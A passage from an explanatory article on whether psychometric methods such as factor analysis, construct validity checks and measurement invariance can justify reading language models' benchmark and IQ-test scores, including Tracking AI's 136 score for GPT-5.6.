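| A | 30 | 35 | 40 | 45 |
| B | 60 | 55 | 35 | 40 |
| C | 45 | 50 | 70 | 65 |
| D | 80 | 75 | 60 | 55 |
| E | 65 | 60 | 85 | 90 |
| F | 90 | 95 | 80 | 75 |

Model D scores higher than model E on both reasoning tests but lower on both knowledge tests. Matrix scores correlate at 0.97 with letter series, but only at 0.51 with vocabulary and 0.41 with history.

Factor analysis, the method Cattell used in 1963, is a way to look for a few factors behind correlations like these. In the simplest case there is one factor, and each test's correlation with it is called the test's loading. The correlation between two tests should then equal the product of their loadings, so tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should correlate at 0.72.

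A single factor can't explain the correlations in the table. Matrices and letter series have a correlation of 0.97, so both would need loadings of at least 0.97 on that factor. The same is true of vocabulary and history. Matrices and vocabulary would then have a correlation of at least 0.94, but theirs is 0.51. The correlations require a second factor, which separates reasoning from knowledge.

Even so, a single dimension accounts for about 73% of the variation in these scores, because models that reason well also tend to know more. The second dimension accounts for about 25%. A large general factor is therefore compatible with a separate reasoning ability, which would appear in the variation that the general factor leaves unexplained.

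### The general factor in language models

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) analysed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests. All the tests were positively correlated with each other. The average correlation was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people, and the general factor accounted for 66% of the variation, compared with 40% to 50% for people. Part of the difference may come from the tests, because many had hundreds of questions, which makes scores more reliable, and they covered a narrower range of abilities than a full intelligence test does.

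Ilić and Gignac expected to find four abilities beneath the general factor: fluid reasoning, mathematical knowledge, reading and writing, and specialized knowledge. That model failed because it gave some quantities impossible negative values. A simpler model with no separate factor for fluid reasoning fitted acceptably. It had a general factor and one smaller factor that combined reading with knowledge.

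This is weak evidence against fluid reasoning in models, because the tests used to measure it were poor. Two of the three were sets of mathematics problems. The third, HellaSwag, asks for the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, such as a woman trying to bathe a dog that keeps running away. HellaSwag correlated at only 0.45 and 0.58 with the other two "fluid" tests but at 0.83 to 0.86 with the knowledge tests, so it badly fails the discriminant requirement. Ilić and Gignac accept that none of the three was a pure test of fluid reasoning and that matrix puzzles would have been better.

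They also leave open whether the general factor reflects intelligence or achievement. A student with top marks in every subject may be quick to work out new things or may have studied everything, and differences among students in either respect would produce a general factor. Ilić and Gignac cite a challenge that the psychologist Douglas Detterman set in 2011, after IBM's Watson won *Jeopardy!*. A computer would take new IQ tests written by experts, and in the harder version nobody could add data or algorithms to suit the questions. Ilić and Gignac suggest that modern models partly meet this standard, since developers know they shouldn't train on the tests, but add that models often fail to generalize what they have learned. Factor analysis can't settle the matter because it uses only the pattern of scores, not how the models produced them.

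Haznitrama and colleagues analysed a newer set of 156 models on ten benchmarks, including science questions, programming, competition mathematics and following instructions. One factor accounted for 75% of the variation, and every benchmark loaded on it at 0.76 or higher. A standard check on the number of factors supported only one. They conclude that many current benchmarks measure much the same thing. But none of the ten used matrices, so we can't tell from this analysis whether matrix scores would have loaded on the same factor.

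### Why models might have a general factor

If a psychologist gave the same tests to children aged five to fifteen, the older children would do better on all of them. The results would show a strong general factor even if reasoning and vocabulary were only loosely related among children of the same age. Language models differ in size and release date much as these children differ in age.

Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between a model's general factor score and its number of parameters, with most of the gain coming below about 10 billion. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, studied more than 4,000 models on six benchmarks and also found that larger models did reliably better on the general factor. After they controlled for that factor, size still helped on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test, but made almost no difference on two sets of hard reasoning questions. This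 is weak evidence that knowledge and reasoning are separate abilities in models, partly because one of the two reasoning sets, GPQA, also requires advanced scientific knowledge.

Release date explains only part of the correlation between models' scores. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that one dimension accounted for 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks. Removing the steady improvement over time reduced that share to 77%. Krakauer lists two other causes that don't apply to people in the same way: models train on overlapping text, and developers work to improve their scores on well-known benchmarks.

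Krakauer also looked for specialized abilities by removing the general factor and examining what was left. Competition mathematics and hard science questions still had a correlation of 0.59, while most other pairs of tests were negatively correlated. Krakauer sees specialization beneath the general factor, but the negative correlations are weak evidence of it. When five tests contribute about equally to a general factor, removing it leaves remainders that nearly cancel out, so their average correlation has to be close to −0.25, and Krakauer's was −0.24.

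Another problem is that many models on public leaderboards are altered copies of a few originals, which developers have trained further, compressed or merged with one another. Hardy and colleagues call this "pseudo-replication." If a study includes 100 models, 50 derived from one strong original and 50 from one weak one, almost any two tests will be correlated because the strong family scores higher on both, even though the study has in effect compared only two models.

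Related models write similarly enough that *PhyloLM* (2024) could recover known model families from the text they produce. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) links similarity between models to failing on the same questions. Ilić and Gignac tried to deal with the problem by discarding 85% of their initial 3,862 models, partly by comparing the models' names. Their results barely changed when they kept more models, which is reassuring, but related models with different names could have remained in every version of the sample.

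The general factor may still be real, since a larger model may reason better because it is larger. But two tests can correlate strongly across models without drawing on the same ability, so a high correlation is weaker evidence of a shared ability in models than in people of the same age.

### Matrices and ARC-AGI-2

The best direct evidence involves ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out from a few examples how one coloured grid becomes another. The AI researcher François Chollet argued in 2019 that a high benchmark score shows skill, which developers can produce with enough training data, rather than intelligence. The puzzles follow his ideas, so each has its own rule. That makes it reasonable to look for convergent evidence by comparing ARC-AGI-2 scores with matrix scores.

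Haznitrama and colleagues compared matrix scores with published ARC-AGI-2 scores, which were available for six of their ten models. Only the relationship between the scores matters here.

| Model | Picture matrices | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.0% | 31.1% |
| GPT-5 | 27.9% | 9.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.1% | 4.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.1% | 5.9% |
| o4-mini | 20.7% | 6.1% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 10.0% | 5.3% |

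The paper reports a correlation of 0.87 between the two tests, but picture matrices correlated at only 0.09 with the models' average on 11 general benchmarks. The paper interprets this low correlation as a sign that picture matrices isolate a kind of abstract visual reasoning that standard benchmarks often miss. We would hope to see this pattern in a test of fluid reasoning.

Six models are too few to establish it, however. The usual way to find the uncertainty in a correlation r is Fisher's method, which first converts it to

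z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

For r = 0.87, Fisher's z is 1.33. Its standard error is 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of models, so for six models it is 0.58. The 95% interval for z is 1.33 ± 1.96 × 0.58, or about 0.20 to 2.46, which converts back to correlations of 0.20 to 0.99, so the true relationship could be anywhere from quite weak to nearly perfect. Even this interval is probably too narrow, because the method assumes that the models are independent, and two of the six came from Google and two from OpenAI. With fifty unrelated models, the same correlation would have an interval of 0.78 to 0.92.

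Much of the correlation depends on Gemini 3 Pro, which was far ahead on ARC-AGI-2 and first on matrices. Without it, the scores in the table give a correlation of about 0.65, and with only five models the interval around that correlation includes zero. Those five models scored between 4.9% and 9.9% on ARC-AGI-2, so there was little variation for matrix scores to predict.

The contrast with general benchmarks is also uncertain. Haznitrama and colleagues don't say how many models the correlation of 0.09 is based on. If they used all ten, the interval runs from −0.57 to 0.68, which overlaps a good deal with the interval for ARC-AGI-2. The two correlations would also be based on different groups of models. Qwen3-VL-235B and GLM 4.6V had the highest and third-highest matrix scores, but neither had an ARC-AGI-2 result. If these two did less well on general benchmarks than on matrices, they could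 have lowered the correlation with general benchmarks but not the one with ARC-AGI-2. A fair comparison would use the same models for both correlations.

Haznitrama and colleagues also paired their other two psychological tests with benchmarks that seemed to need the same abilities. The correlations were 0.43 and 0.24, and neither was statistically significant. Only the matrix correlation was significant, and its p-value of .024 would miss the threshold of about .017 after correcting for three comparisons. The result justifies little more than repeating the study with more models.

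A larger set of human tests gave similarly mixed results. *Human Cognitive Benchmarks Reveal Foundational Visual Gaps in MLLMs* (2025) introduces VisFactor, which adapts 20 human cognitive tests for vision-language models. VisFactor scores correlated at 0.93 with scores on a set of visual puzzles, which is good convergent evidence. They also correlated at 0.81 with MMMU-Pro, a broad benchmark covering many academic subjects, and at −0.49 with MathVista, a test of visual mathematics. The paper counts the negative correlation as discriminant evidence, but a test of a different ability should have a weaker correlation, not a clearly negative one, especially when scores on nearly all benchmarks rise together. The negative correlation may be due more to which models happened to have scores on both tests than to how the abilities are related.

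### How to test validity properly

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) proposes a more systematic way to look for convergent and discriminant evidence in models' scores.

Kearns's method, the "structured capabilities model," estimates several abilities at once from many test scores. Each ability depends partly on the logarithm of a model's size and partly on something that size doesn't explain. The abilities then determine the expected score on each test through a curve:

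expected score = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability on whatever the test requires, b is the test's difficulty, a is how sharply scores rise with ability, and c is the score from guessing. For matrices with eight options, c is 0.125, so a model whose ability equals the difficulty would score about 56%. The curve reflects that scores can't go above 100% and rarely fall much below chance. Each test also has its own error term, which accounts for quirks such as confusing instructions.

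Kearns tried this on 4,395 models and 19 tasks, such as detecting sarcasm and tracking shuffled objects. In an ordinary factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared. In the new statistical model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the general factor found by Ilić and Gignac is best explained as a stand-in for model size.

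That conclusion goes too far. Kearns also ran a version with the curve but without size, and its three largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same as before. So the curve seems to have broken up the dominant factor, and including size made little difference.

The method did better at prediction. Kearns hid each task in turn and predicted the best models' scores on it from their scores on the other 18. The method beat predictions from model size alone on all 19 tasks, so scores on other tests carry information that size doesn't. It also beat an older method on 12 of the 19, but its average advantage over that method was well within what chance could produce.

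None of the 19 tasks was a matrix test, but the same approach could be applied to one. Researchers would give many models from separate families several knowledge tests and several reasoning tests in different formats, including matrices. If matrices measure fluid reasoning, they should share a factor with the other reasoning tests and have a low loading on the knowledge factor. Matrix scores should also help predict results on a reasoning test left out of the analysis, and do so better than model size or knowledge scores alone.

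A simpler check is to calculate the correlation between two tests among models of the same size. If the original correlation is r, and the two tests have correlations of s and t with size, the adjusted correlation is

(r − s × t) / √((1 − s²)(1 − t²))

Suppose matrix scores correlate 0.80 with letter series and 0.70 with vocabulary, which looks like poor discriminant evidence. Suppose also that model size correlates 0.80 with matrices, 0.80 with letter series and 0.85 with vocabulary. After controlling for size, matrices correlate 0.44 with letter series and 0.06 with vocabulary. Matrices would then be related to letter series for some reason other than size, but hardly related to vocabulary. This would be much better evidence of fluid reasoning than the original correlations.

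If larger models reason better because they are larger, adjusting for size removes some real differences in reasoning, so researchers should report results with and without the adjustment. They should also analyse text and picture matrices separately, and give models that accept pictures a simple shape-recognition test. Otherwise, picture matrices could share a factor with other visual puzzles only because some models recognise shapes better than others.

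## Does an IQ score mean anything for a language model?

An IQ score shows how a language model's result on a test compares with people's results. It measures the model's ability only if the test works the same way for models as for people, and nobody has shown that for matrix puzzles.

In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models scored 136 on an unpublished IQ test from the website Tracking AI. ETtoday's *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026) put that score above 99% of people. The percentile is calculated correctly, but it is less clear what it shows about the models.

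### Tracking AI's two tests

The American journalist Maxim Lott runs Tracking AI, which tests more than 30 models every week. According to *门萨智商测试被AI考爆了！151满分登顶，99.97%人类被碾压* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal NetEase, some models get the puzzles as pictures and others as written descriptions. Each published score is the average of a model's last seven attempts.

One of the two tests, Mensa Norway's *IQ Test*, is public. It has 35 picture puzzles of rising difficulty, such as a three-by-three grid with an empty box and six possible answers. People have 25 minutes, get one point for each right answer, and receive a score between 85 and 145. Mensa Norway warns that the test is no substitute for a professional one, and Mensa International's *Mensa IQ Challenge* offers it "for entertainment purposes only".

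Tracking AI keeps its other test offline so that models are less likely to have trained on the puzzles. But this also prevents outsiders from checking how hard those puzzles are for people.

The table shows how the scores have changed. The figures for o3 and GPT-5.4 Pro come from CryptoSlate's *GPT-5.4 Pro jumps to 150 IQ on MESNA Norway test*.

| Date | Model | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | Weakest models | Public | 64 |
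| September 2024 | o1 | Public | About 120 |
| 2025 | o3 | Public | 136 |
| 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | Public | 150 |
| July 2026 | Claude 5 Fable | Unpublished | 130 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra | Unpublished | 136 |
| September 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Public | 145 |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra | Public | 151 |

The two models at the bottom of the table answered all 35 public puzzles correctly, so the public test can no longer show whether a newer model is better.

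GPT-5.6 Sol scored nine points higher on the public test than on the unpublished one. Contamination could explain the gap, but so could a mismatch between the two scales. Giving both tests to the same people would help check for a mismatch, which would make their scores differ too. A one-line summary in DoNews' *ClaudeFable5.1* states that a new confidential test supports the perfect scores, but it gives no figures.

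### How a raw score becomes an IQ

The number of right answers on a test is a raw score. To turn it into an IQ, psychologists give the test to a large sample of people who represent the population, and work out what share of them each raw score beats. They then find how many standard deviations above the average that share corresponds to on a bell curve. If that number is z, then

IQ = 100 + 15z

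Someone who does better than 84% of people is one standard deviation above the average, so their IQ is 115. A score of 136 is 2.4 standard deviations above the average, since (136 − 100) / 15 = 2.4. About 99.2% of people score lower than that, and roughly one in 120 scores higher.

An IQ is therefore a rank, not an amount, so a score of 136 doesn't mean 36% more intelligence than average. When people's raw scores rise over the generations, psychologists reset the scale so that the average is 100 again. A model with the same raw score as before would then have a lower IQ.

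Very high scores are hard to pin down. A score of 151 is 3.4 standard deviations above the average, which only about one person in 3,000 would reach, so even a sample of several thousand people would contain very few of them. Mensa Norway stops at 145, but Lott extends the scale for models. 网易 reports that 35 right answers give 151, that 34 give 148, and that the weakest early models got 64 with six right. All three figures fit a simple formula:

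IQ = 46 + 3 × right answers

Each puzzle thus seems to be worth three points, which makes the gap between 145 and 151 a matter of two puzzles.

An IQ score on Lott's scale isn't enough to show that a test taker has any ability to measure, because the formula gives a score to anything that produces answers. Rolling a die to choose among the six options on every puzzle would yield about six correct answers out of 35 and an IQ of about 64, even though a die has no intelligence. That score is 2.4 standard deviations below the average, as far below it as GPT-5.6 is above.

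GPT-5.6 did far better than random guessing. But even the claim that it outperformed 99% of people assumes that the scale came from a representative sample and that the model did the same task as the people. The second assumption is false for a model that works from a written description. To conclude that the model also *reasons* better than 99% of people, we would need to know that the puzzles were about as new to it as to them, and that the test has measurement invariance.

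### Equal scores, different difficulties

A test lacks measurement invariance if its scores relate differently, in different groups, to the ability it is meant to measure. In an invented example, a person and a model each take 40 matrices, ten of each of four kinds.

| Kind of matrix | Person | Model |
|---|---|---|
| One rule, large figures | 10 | 10 |
| One rule, small figures | 10 | 6 |
| Three rules, large figures | 5 | 9 |
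| Three rules, small figures | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 30 | 30 |

A person and a language model with the same total score would get the same IQ, even if the person loses points only when there are several rules to keep track of and the model loses most of its points when the figures are small. In that case, the model seems to be better than the person at reasoning but worse at seeing the figures.

Now suppose the designers replace the ten one-rule matrices that have small figures with ten more three-rule matrices that have large ones. The person's total falls to about 25, and the model's rises to about 33. Other people's totals would fall too, because most people find extra rules hard, and the designers would adjust the scale to allow for this. The person's IQ would then hardly change, but the model's would jump, although neither had become better or worse at reasoning. A model's IQ could therefore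 depend a great deal on which puzzles the designers chose, while a person's is fairly stable under changes like this because people tend to find the same things hard.

*Position*, the paper that compared human tests of AI to a pulse monitor on a robot, gives the formal definition. Let X be the score, ξ the ability and g the group. The test is invariant if

F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

F describes how likely each score is. In words, once we know a solver's ability, learning whether the solver is a person or a model shouldn't change what score we expect. In the example it would, because a person and a model with equal reasoning ability would still have different chances of solving a matrix with small figures.

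Researchers usually check this one item at a time, often with the equation

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

Xᵢ is the score on item i, and εᵢ is chance variation. The loading λᵢ is how strongly the item reflects the ability, and αᵢ is the expected score for a solver of average ability, for whom ξ is zero. The model in the example has a lower α than people on items with small figures. It may also have a lower λ, since better reasoning won't help much if the model has misread the shapes.

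A weaker form of invariance requires only that the loadings match. That would support the view that the items reflect the same ability in both groups, but it wouldn't justify ranking a model against people, because α could still differ. A low α lowers a model's score however well it reasons, and a high α, perhaps from practice on similar puzzles, raises it. The model's IQ could therefore understate or overstate how well it reasons compared with people.

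### The case against human tests

*Position* argues that it is an "ontological error" to treat a model's score on a human test as a measurement of the human trait. Its main point is that a test is designed for a particular population. Designers use people from that population to choose the items, set the scale and check what the scores predict. The test can fail even for people outside that population, as a college entrance exam would for young children. A model differs from the original population much more than a child does, and the trait itself may not exist in models in the same form.

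This matters because people use test scores to make predictions. An article from the University of Sydney (2026) points out that passing the bar exam is a good sign that a student will be a competent lawyer, because the understanding needed to pass carries over to the job. For a language model, a pass shows only that it can produce answers that look correct. *Position* describes how a Wyoming judge sanctioned three lawyers for citing cases that AI had invented.

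Scientific American's *I Gave ChatGPT an IQ Test. Here's What I Discovered* describes how a psychologist gave ChatGPT the questions from a human intelligence test in 2023. ChatGPT got a verbal IQ of 155, according to NetEase (网易), but couldn't name the father of Sebastian's children. A person with that score would almost certainly see that the answer is Sebastian. Current models are much stronger, so this is poor evidence about what they can do, but it shows that a model can score high without the simpler abilities we take for granted in a high-scoring person.

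*Position* also argues that many studies test for human-like traits with methods that would almost always find them. For example, a model could roughly match the human average on a personality questionnaire by giving the same answer to every question. Some questions are reverse-scored, so its scores would fall near the middle of the scale, where human averages often are. A high matrix score is harder to get by accident, though a model trained on enough similar puzzles could still get one without fluid reasoning.

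The paper's check for invariance uses a personality test. One item is about whether the test-taker is inventive and finds clever ways to do things. Among 470 people, the item had a loading of 0.60 on open-mindedness, so that trait accounted for about 36% of the variation in their answers (0.60²). When GPT-4 took the test 100 times, the loading was 0.25, so the trait accounted for about 6%.

This is weak evidence about IQ tests. The 100 results came from a single model, so they differed mainly because of randomness in how it chose its words. If one person took a personality test 100 times, even a good one, the small changes in their answers might not follow the pattern of differences among people either. The paper acknowledges that treating one model as a population is disputable. Personality items also have no right answer, whereas a matrix puzzle does, and a solver needs some way of getting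 it.

A better check would compare many models with many people on the same matrices. But *Position* points out that researchers haven't agreed on what counts as a representative sample of models.

The paper proposes developing tests specifically for AI, based on traits that distinguish models from one another. It notes that AI researchers can do things that psychologists can't, such as changing a model's training and seeing whether its scores change as the theory predicts. They can also give every model the same training on a task before comparing them. For matrix puzzles, that might reduce the advantage of models that had already seen many similar ones.

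*Position* makes a strong case that anyone who interprets a model's IQ score as they would a person's has to justify doing so. It doesn't show that this interpretation is false, and it concedes that nobody can prove that models lack a human trait such as personality. Its advice to stop using human tests on models goes further than its argument requires, because these tests have other uses.

### What comparisons with people are good for

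An IQ score makes a model's result easy to understand by comparing it with people's results, whereas a score of 30 out of 35 puzzles means little to someone who has never tried them. A fixed scale also lets people make predictions and check them. The Deep Dive's *OpenAI’s Latest Chatbot Aces IQ Test* quotes Lott's forecast, made when o1 was the leading model, that AIs would start "breaking 140 IQ in 2026". They did so, at least on the public test. *Position* itself accepts that benchmarks are useful for ranking models and tracking progress.

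Another use is to compare which puzzles are hard for people and for models. On the public test, nearly every model solved the first ten puzzles, while five solved number 35 and two solved number 33. Mensa Norway arranged the puzzles in order of difficulty for people, so roughly the same puzzles seem to be easy for people and models. This is some evidence of a shared source of difficulty, but later puzzles may have more complicated drawings and longer written descriptions. A model could then fail them because it misread the puzzle, while a person failed because they lost track of the rules.

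Haznitrama and colleagues made a more formal comparison in their NeuroCognition study. They ranked test conditions by how well people did and checked whether each model's scores followed the same order. The rank correlation between two people's scores was typically 0.79. Of the ten models, Gemini 3 Pro (0.79) and GPT-5 (0.72) had similar correlations with people, while the other eight were near zero or negative. Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that the top two models share some structure with human cognition.

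That conclusion is doubtful, and the finding isn't about matrices at all. It covers ten conditions, six from the game of finding tokens in boxes and four from the card-sorting test, with 11 people. On average, people scored higher in all six versions of the box game than in any version of card sorting. A model that did the same would match people quite well even if its order *within* each test was random. The box game would take ranks 1 to 6, with an average of 3.5, and card sorting would take ranks 7 to 10, with an average of 8.5. The overall average is 5.5, so the expected correlation is

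(6 × 2² + 4 × 3²) / 82.5 = 0.73

where 82.5 is the sum of the squared distances of all ten ranks from 5.5. This is about the same as GPT-5's result.

The scoring formulas also helped produce the human pattern. A perfect player scores 1 in the box game. In card sorting, the score for each rule is five divided by the number of guesses the player needs to get five right in a row. Even a perfect player usually gets one guess wrong when the rule changes, and so needs six guesses and scores 5/6, or 0.83. Any solver that was very good at both tests would tend to follow the human order. Seven of the eight models that didn't match people scored below 0.05 on at least one picture version of the box game, so the comparison may mostly show which models can play from a picture.

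The same study makes a better case for using adapted human tests to diagnose problems. When people could see a record of their earlier moves in the box game, their average score rose from 0.90 to 0.98, and they blamed most of their mistakes on forgetting which boxes they had opened. The models always had that record, yet many still did badly with pictures. They had trouble using information that was in front of them, while people mainly had trouble remembering it. A researcher can learn from this difference without assuming that the test measures the same ability in both groups.

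Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), in *Machine Psychometrics*, defend a similar middle position. They would keep the methods of psychological testing but use them to describe models in their own terms, with a profile of several traits instead of a single rank. Their profile mainly concerns whether to trust a model and includes traits such as how easily a user can sway it. A profile for matrix puzzles might instead give separate scores for reading the figures, finding the rules, applying them, and handling a changed layout. That would be more informative than the single score of 136.

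### Solving puzzles, reasoning fluidly and having an IQ

Reports of an IQ of 136 tend to run together three claims that need different evidence.

The claim that GPT-5.6 *solves these puzzles* well is easy to support because it needs only a fair test with correct marking. The puzzles were unpublished, so memorized answers are an unlikely explanation. The claim also doesn't depend on whether the model works the way people do.

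To claim that the model *reasons fluidly*, we would have to show that it solves these puzzles by working out unfamiliar rules and that it also succeeds on other kinds of problems. The high scores make this more plausible than it was when models were guessing, but a model could also score well by recognizing familiar kinds of rules.

The claim that the model *has an IQ* is different again, because an IQ is a position among people. A model could be excellent at fluid reasoning and still have no meaningful position on a human scale, if puzzles are hard for it for different reasons than they are for people. An IQ is also meant to reflect a person's general ability, so a full intelligence test includes several kinds of task. A matrix test alone is a narrower measure, even for people.

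More modestly, the score of 136 could be read as a prediction that GPT-5.6 will beat about 99% of people on similar puzzles given under similar conditions. A chess program can likewise be rated on the same scale as human players, because the rating only predicts the results of games and doesn't imply that the program thinks like a grandmaster. This reading of the score is reasonable and easy to test, but the prediction might fail if the next set of puzzles had smaller figures or a different mix of rules.
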